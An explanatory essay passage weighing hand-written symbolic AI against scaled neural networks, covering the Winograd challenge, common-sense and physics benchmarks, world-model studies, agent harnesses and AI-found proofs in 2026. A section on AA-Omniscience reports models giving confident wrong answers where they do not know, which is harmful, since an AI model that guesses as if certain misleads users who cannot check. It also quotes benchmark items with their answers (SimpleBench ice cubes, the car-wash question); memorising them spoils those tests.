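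Marcus's most important argument is that machines still have to represent common sense and reason with it, even if Lenat's approach with Cyc was the wrong one. In 2023 he believed that language models gave only an illusion of common sense, because a small change in the wording of a question could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Lenat adapted his sentences about the police and the demonstrators from a 1972 thesis by Terry Winograd. In each one, the reader has to work out who "they" are. Lenat thought that statistics about words could not settle such questions. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned sentences of this kind into a test.

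*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the challenge works. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what the pronoun refers to, which in this example means saying which object is too large or too small.

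Simple tricks don't work with this design. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right for one sentence in each pair and wrong for the other, so it should score 50 percent. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from word associations. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Davis, who wrote most of the published examples, could write only about three an hour.

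At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score clearly above chance, 57.1 percent, to 2018. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5 percent, and that November another team reached 90.1 percent. Both teams took transformers already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on pronoun problems, without giving them any rules about trophies or suitcases. The November team had paid online workers to write about 44,000 such problems, a collection called WinoGrande.

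So if learning from text counts as statistics, Lenat was wrong about his own example. He was still proposing in 2019, according to Liu, that Cyc and Wolfram's software could solve the challenge together, but no score for Cyc has ever appeared.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and two of Levesque's collaborators on the challenge, concluded that solving these problems does not show that a system has common sense. They had assumed that a program with enough knowledge to pass would know much more, but researchers could train a program for this one kind of question. It was also hard to tell whether word associations could help a program answer a question, because that depends on which texts someone searches.

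In February 2011, long before the challenge was beaten, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis in an email that clever engineers would solve it without solving the problem of understanding. This early warning counts against the objection that the inventors changed their standard only because they had lost. Later experiments supported Hofstadter's prediction. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave models no extra training on pronouns and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. Under these conditions, the models did about as well as chance.

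The success of 2019 depended partly on special training, but larger models later achieved much of the same result without it. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent on the original sentences without any extra training or examples. Many of the sentences had appeared in its training text, but OpenAI found that removing them lowered the score only slightly. On WinoGrande, which is harder, GPT-3 scored 70.2 percent under the same conditions. In 2023 GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent on WinoGrande with a few examples in its prompt, compared with about 94 percent for people.

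### Everyday and physical reasoning

Newer tests use questions that are easy for people but have misleading details. One question on SimpleBench, a test by the creator of the YouTube channel AI Explained, describes someone dropping ice cubes into a pan while frying an egg. It gives the number of cubes for some of the minutes and an average, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, though the figures make the question look like an arithmetic problem. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent in November 2025, compared with an average of 83.7 percent for a small group of people.

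Another question spread online in February 2026: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. The software company Opper put the question to 53 models, and only 11 answered correctly on the first try. When it asked each model ten times, five models were right every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent correctly chose to drive.

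The car wash question shows why Lenat wanted explicit rules. A program with the rule that a car must be at the car wash to be washed would never recommend walking, provided it recognized that the rule applied. But some networks answered correctly every time, which shows that the rule can also be learned. One question is a weak basis for ranking models, and both tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

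Much physical common sense never appears in text, so video may be a better source. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested Meta's V-JEPA, an earlier version of the video model that LeCun's design inspired. The model had learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. They scored a pair as correct if the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip.

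V-JEPA was right on 98 percent of pairs in IntPhys, a standard test. Even versions trained on a single week of video did better than chance. Nobody had given the model the rule that objects continue to exist when out of sight, which is the kind of fact that Cyc's staff wrote by hand.

Models did much worse on more complicated scenes. Later that year *IntPhys 2*, by Florian Bordes and colleagues, reported that most models scored about 50 percent on realistic scenes, no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect. The scenes tested the principles that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and can't pass through one another. Infants seem to grasp most of these principles in their first year, so failing this test is a more serious problem for the models of 2025 than failing trick questions about ice.

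### Whether sequences teach a model of the world

A model can answer correctly by representing the situation accurately or by relying on a collection of shortcuts. In the Othello and New York experiments, researchers tried to distinguish the two by training transformers on sequences from small worlds whose true state they knew.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Each game was written only as a list of squares. The network learned to predict legal next moves and gave an illegal one about once in 10,000 predictions. When the researchers left every game with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the network still did almost as well on those games, so it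 had not just memorised sequences.

Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers to read the board from the network's internal vectors. These classifiers got the state of a square wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for classifiers trained on a network with random parameters. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers altered the vectors as if a disc had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

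This is strong evidence that predicting a sequence can teach a network about the world behind it. But a later analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), found that the network seemed to compute the board by combining many narrow rules, such as one for a particular line of squares after a particular move, rather than applying a general rule for flipping discs. Such a collection of rules can be almost perfect on ordinary games and still have gaps.

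In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' directions were nearly always valid, so the researchers tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same junction as equivalent. Someone with an accurate map would give the same directions from that junction however they had reached it, but the networks often did not.

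The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' answers and found streets that don't exist, some running over the top of others. Because of these errors, one network handled detours badly. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the share of its routes that were valid fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

The type of training data helps explain why the two studies reached different results. Vafa's team also tested networks trained on Othello and found that one trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. Random games include many foolish moves that champions would never play, so they show more of the rules. Similarly, in the Manhattan tests, a network trained on random walks handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes.

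Human writing more closely resembles championship games and efficient routes. People seldom describe walking to a car wash without the car, or explain why they didn't. This supports Lenat's worry about unwritten knowledge, but it suggests a different remedy from his. Developers could train models on more varied experience, including mistakes and their results, which reinforcement learning and video provide to some extent.

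### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Another advantage of a knowledge base over a language model is that it can report when it finds no answer. A language model always has a most probable next token, so unless it has learned to decline, it may give a false answer as confidently as a true one.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. The table uses figures from two of the firm's autumn 2026 reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

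| Model | Reasoning setting | Share of unknown answers guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so it also gives about 24 wrong answers and declines the other 16. The other guesses as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon, so it gives one or two wrong answers and declines the rest. A user who can't check the answers would be right to trust the second model much more.

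The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero however little it knew. But the rate varies widely among strong models, which shows that learning from data doesn't make frequent guessing unavoidable. All of these models are large neural networks, so the difference probably comes from how developers train them and what the training rewards.

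In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that ordinary tests encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. Changing the scoring is much easier than writing down everything a model might be asked. But it can't give a model Cyc's record of where each fact came from, and a doctor or auditor may need that record even when the answer is right.

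### Knowledge bases written by language models

If language models have learned much of the common sense that Lenat wanted people to write down, the models could write it down instead. People could then inspect the statements, correct them and use them in a symbolic program.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Peter West and colleagues used GPT-3 to write down common sense. They showed it a few examples from ATOMIC, a collection of statements by online workers about everyday events, such as what someone probably wants after giving a friend a present. GPT-3 then wrote 6.5 million more, about ten times as many as people had written. People judged 10,000 of the new statements, and the researchers used those judgements to train a second network to filter the rest.

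| Collection | Statements | Share that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| Written by GPT-3 | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3's after strict filtering | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The filtered collection was larger and more accurate than the human one. A model about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, trained on the filtered collection, also produced better common-sense statements than GPT-3. This method resembles Lenat and Marcus's proposal to train models on statements derived by Cyc, except that a network wrote the statements.

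For a larger project called GPTKB, Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues asked a model for facts about one subject, then about every subject those facts mentioned, and so on. Their 2025 version contains about 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 and cost roughly $14,000. Cyc had less than a third as many statements and cost more than 10,000 times as much.

The comparison makes GPTKB look better than it is. Its statements are simple links, as in a knowledge graph, and can't express much of what CycL can. Nobody checked most of them. GPT-4.1 also often used several names for the same thing, and a symbolic program would treat these as different things unless somebody merged them. If GPT-4.1 learned something false, the knowledge base probably contains it too.

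Some researchers still want people to organise the work. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) say that the goal behind Cyc persists despite the success of other knowledge resources. After a workshop with over 50 researchers, they propose an open framework in which many contributors would share modules of knowledge and follow common conventions. This would avoid the secrecy that kept outsiders from using or testing Cyc.

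Such a project could have language models draft the statements while people and logical programs check them for errors, which would make Lenat's original goal far cheaper to reach. But it would reverse the order he thought necessary, in which people first write down common sense so that a machine can learn to read. West's and Hu's teams could build their collections only because a machine had already learned to read.

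## Whether tools, proof checkers and agent software count as symbolic methods

Like a knowledge base written by GPT-4.1, most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are hard to assign to either side of the debate. They surround a large neural network with ordinary programs, so supporters of scale and of symbolic methods often cite the same system as evidence.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose someone asks a coding agent why a shop's sales report shows the wrong total. The model writes a request to open the file that adds up the sales. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model finds that the file counts refunds as sales, then writes a correction and a request to run the shop's tests. A Python interpreter runs them, one fails, and the harness passes the error message back to the model. After another correction the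 tests pass, and the model writes its reply to the user. *A Technical Analysis for AI/ML Practitioners* explains that this loop continues until the model's output contains no tool request.

This agent has four parts: the model, the code it writes, a checker (here, the tests) and the harness. The basic loop is short, but commercial harnesses contain much more. After the source code of Claude Code leaked, Marcus pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. Part of Claude Code's software handles the model's errors. According to the programmer Armin Ronacher, it retries malformed requests, accepts alternative names for the same setting and repairs faulty characters.

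### Marcus's claim and the reply

In July 2025 Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that AI companies had adopted symbolic methods without admitting it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2018 that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that OpenAI had since put programs inside by giving its models a Python interpreter. He quoted Chollet, who considers any combination of a language model and a code interpreter obviously neurosymbolic.

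Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. It showed that further training was bringing smaller gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while tools raised the score from about 25 percent to nearly 40. But the tools included web search, so some of the gain came from looking up what people had written, which has little to do with applying rules.

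In 2026 Marcus extended the argument to harnesses. In a May post, he credited Claude Code's success to 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code working with a leading language model (Marcus, 2026). In another, he called the companies' use of harnesses "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years (Marcus, 2026).

Believers in scale reply that a person who uses a calculator still does the thinking, because the person decides what to calculate, enters it and judges whether the result makes sense. They argue that a model does all this and usually writes the program too, without anyone having to define a concept such as a refund for it. A commenter in a forum thread on the essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called Marcus's claim a surrender, since by that standard the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. In a thread started by the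 user QueensGambit, another commenter said that the models' ability to chain many tool requests was itself a major improvement. Auto-GPT, an open-source program, ran GPT-4 in a similar loop in 2023 and often got stuck.

The two sides also disagree about whether models learn to use the tools that people write, such as interpreters. Marcus wrote in 2025 that companies were building in this ability rather than having models learn it. Evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts him. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Seed-Prover 1.5, a system whose model ByteDance trained to call tools. Ronacher thinks Anthropic probably trains its recent models with Claude Code or something very similar.

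By Chollet's definition, Marcus is right that these agents are neurosymbolic. That doesn't settle whether general intelligence requires people to write down knowledge about the world or rules for reasoning about it.

### Who supplies the structure

To decide whether a tool, proof checker or agent program counts as a symbolic method, it helps to ask who supplied the structure that solves the problem, whether that structure serves one subject or many, and how the system performs without it. The case for hand-written symbolic AI is strongest when people wrote the rules for a particular subject and the system fails without them.

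| Program | Who supplies the structure | Range | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | People wrote the statements and designed the inference engines | Meant for everything, but new uses needed new statements | Nothing is left |
| Lean | People wrote the rules of logic and most of the library; a model can write the proofs | Any mathematics that someone can state formally | The model can still write proofs, but people have to find the mistakes |
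| Python interpreter | People designed the language; the model writes each program | Almost any calculation | Long calculations become slower and less reliable |
| Harness | People wrote the loop and the tools, and sometimes a plan for dividing the work | Usually many subjects | The model can answer but can't act or keep notes outside its text |

Lean comes closest to Cyc because of Mathlib, its library of known mathematics, which holds more than 200,000 theorems and has hundreds of contributors. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes Mathlib among the symbolic systems that depend on careful expert work and are confined to one domain. The paper adds that AI systems now contribute Lean proofs too, so formal mathematics is starting to grow in the way Lenat hoped Cyc would. Formal mathematics has an advantage over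 common sense because its theorems are exactly true, not just true by default.

The Python interpreter contains nothing about shops or refunds, so its usefulness is good evidence that a general system benefits from exact calculation, but not that people have to write the system's knowledge by hand. A harness that only runs tools and saves notes is similar to the interpreter, while one that makes the model try several approaches and review each of them contains some human knowledge about how to do research.

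The energy-saving hybrid that Marcus welcomed, a robot planner from Tufts University, supports his side better than Claude Code does. Its developers compared it with networks that turn images and instructions directly into a robot's movements. Marcus reports that on a Tower of Hanoi task with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best network 34 percent. With four blocks, which neither had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the networks never did. A symbolic program does the planning, and removing it would remove most of the ability, but the developers built the hybrid for this one task.

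### The same model with different software

Google's AI co-mathematician is a harness for mathematical research that runs Gemini 3.1 Pro on parallel lines of investigation and makes it review its work. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI tested the system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath without letting the developers see the problems. It solved 23 of 48, or 48 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own had scored 19 percent.

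The model was the same, so the software made the difference. But the software probably also let the model do far more computation, so a fair test of the software's design would give the model as many tokens without it. Newer models soon made a larger difference than the software had. The 48 percent score was a record in May, and an Anthropic model later reached 88 percent on the same tier.

A harness can also make a model perform worse. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic traced two months of user complaints about Claude Code that spring to three separate problems in the harness rather than the model. One was a March change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the harness keep deleting it on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 had a similar cause. In both cases the software mattered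 because it controlled what the model could remember, not because it contained rules about the task.

*Par for the Proof* (2026) separates hand-written rules from the rest of an agent more cleanly. The agent rewrites Lean proofs to make them shorter and faster to check, and a separate program does the same with fixed rules. On a set of practice problems, the fixed rules alone reached a combined score of 43.7. The agent scored 90.9 on the 13 practice problems that were also in the final benchmark. Applying the rules to the agent's finished proofs added at most 0.21 points. Lean was more useful for measuring the proofs, since every tool the agent used relied on those measurements.

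If Ronacher is right about training, a model trained with one harness may do badly with another just because the second is unfamiliar. A low score in any of these comparisons therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the harness is poorly designed.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, puts an explicit search around a language model. One of the problems the team gave it was to fit 26 circles into a square one unit wide so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The system repeats four steps:

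1. An ordinary program picks a promising solution from a store of earlier ones. Each solution is itself a computer program that places the circles.
2. A language model reads this program, along with some other good ones and their scores, and writes a change.
3. The computer runs the new program, checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii.
4. The search program stores the result and uses the score to decide what to build on next.

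AlphaEvolve packed 26 circles into a unit square and raised the best known sum of their radii from 2.634 to 2.635. It also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. Its results on two test problems got worse when its developers removed the evolutionary part.

This division of work resembles AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaEvolve can work on problems in many more subjects than a Go program can because its model can write code about almost anything, but someone has to supply a program that scores the results.

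For mathematical proofs, DeepMind used a similar search in AlphaProof Nexus, which has four versions. The Decoder describes the simplest, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof, Lean checks it, and any error messages go into the next attempt. Other versions add AlphaProof or an evolutionary search. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the full system, which keeps a population of unfinished proofs with marked gaps, has copies of the model alter them, and uses AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. The search ends when a proof has no gaps left and passes the final checks.

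A DeepMind team led by Tsoukalas found that the simplest version of the system, which had no explicit search, could repeat the successes on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although it cost more on the hardest ones. Explicit search saved money here but wasn't essential, though every version included the proof checker.

### Three proofs from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

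OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents ran at once in the group that found the proof, using an internal model. They could run code, read a stored copy of the web and message one another. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and having it checked, so by this account Lean confirmed the proof after the model had found it.

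OpenAI's staff steered the agents a good deal. They told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

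Human mathematicians had also supplied the general approach. Scientific American credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on these problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and took up their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about formulas whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. In 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, for example, flipping x₄ changes the value by 0.5, while flipping x₃ changes it by only 0.1. The theorem guarantees that if the value of such a formula varies a lot and the formula isn't too complicated, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore predict a quantum computer's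 yes-or-no answer on most random inputs by reading the influential bits, without having to read exponentially more bits than the quantum computer does.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. People chose the problem and built the system, and the proof draws on earlier ideas by several mathematicians. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, doesn't know how much the harness around the model contributed compared with the model itself. He trusts the proof because Lean checked it and human experts have understood it (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026).

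DeepMind's result from December is about number systems in which a number can break down into primes in more than one way. If √−5 counts as a whole number, for instance, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A system's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. DeepMind proved one of their predictions, that on average across a large family of these systems, the class group has exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity (the group's equivalent of 1).

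Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says that Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, made the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) adds that Cogentic wrote the Lean versions of the main theorems from start to finish and that Pagano was the only human collaborator.

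These proofs support the wide reading of "scale suffices" very strongly, since large networks with general tools found all of them. They are much weaker evidence about the middle reading, because nobody has published what the same models could do alone. The symbolic part that all three accounts share is Lean, and none of them describes hand-written rules about fluids, polynomials or number systems.

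### Whether a team of agents is a search

The Navier–Stokes effort generated options, evaluated them and pursued the promising ones, as an explicit search does, but it was organised more loosely than Monte Carlo tree search, with no formula to score every option. Agents proposed the approaches, and OpenAI's staff, Codex and other agents judged which ideas were useful. Staff moved agents to the most promising problem.

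Such a team can do more than the same number of separate attempts because its agents communicate. Suppose a proof needs four separate ideas, and each agent independently has a one in ten chance of finding each idea. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding all four, so 50 agents that never communicate have about a 0.5 percent chance of a proof. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one agent finds a given idea is 99.5 percent, and the chance that the team finds all four is about 98 percent. Real agents' attempts are less independent than this, and someone has to recognise the good ideas among the messages, which numbered 2.7 million on Navier–Stokes.

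Teams of weaker models can also solve hard problems. Google (2026) reports that its Teamwork software solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science using Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its cheaper models. But a single agent can also do well if given enough time. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a general agent that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, without parallel runs, though one problem took it 34 hours.

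It is still unclear whether research problems need a team of agents, because developers haven't published a comparison in which one agent gets as many tokens as the whole team. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or about 13 million each. Willison estimates that the whole effort, including the other problems, would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

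The results support the claim that hard new problems require exploring many options. They are weaker evidence that a separate search program must direct the exploring, since general-purpose models and people did much of the directing.

### What a proof checker contributes

Lean matters more as proofs get longer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code when Alpöge used them to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers. At one line per second, eight hours a day, a person would need more than a year and a half to read the code once.

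OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical papers on 6 October 2026 shows how much work is left to people when formal checking is incomplete. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI initially reported Lean proofs for about 42 percent of them. Within days it withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in that field too vague to count as proofs.

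Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Mathlib, told Quanta Magazine that some of OpenAI's formal versions seemed to prove weaker results than the papers did. Cyc had the same difficulty with turning English into logic. A checker can also be too slow. In *h1* (2026), every attempt an AI prover made on one Erdős problem hit Lean's time limit.

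Language models have removed much of the work that kept people from using proof checkers. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 800 hours a page, or 132,800 hours in all, to put OpenAI's 166-page proof into Lean. The model took 17 hours. The estimate is rough, and the comparison is between people's working hours and the running time of a system that may have used many copies of a model. Still, it suggests that scale has made an old symbolic method far more practical.

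Some systems replace the formal checker with another language model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) describes one called OSVerify, along with several agents that write proofs. A model can review an argument in ordinary English, which Lean can't, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the argument is correct.

### Checkers in training

Symbolic programs also help train the models. AlphaProof learned from about 80 million mathematical statements that a program had translated into formal language, according to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026). It attempted proofs, and Lean determined which ones earned a reward. Marra and colleagues list the use of symbolic tools in training alongside their use in finished systems. In 2025, Marcus suspected that most modern models learn partly from data produced by symbolic rules.

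A symbolic program can be necessary for training a reasoning model without being part of the finished model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have had no reward to learn from without a checker during training, but a model keeps what it has learned after the checker is removed. The models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad wrote their proofs in English, without Lean.

Neither side usually has this kind of checker in mind. It may be extremely simple, such as a program that compares a final answer with the correct one, which makes it very different from the store of knowledge that Lenat wanted. But anyone who accepts the middle reading still depends on the checker.
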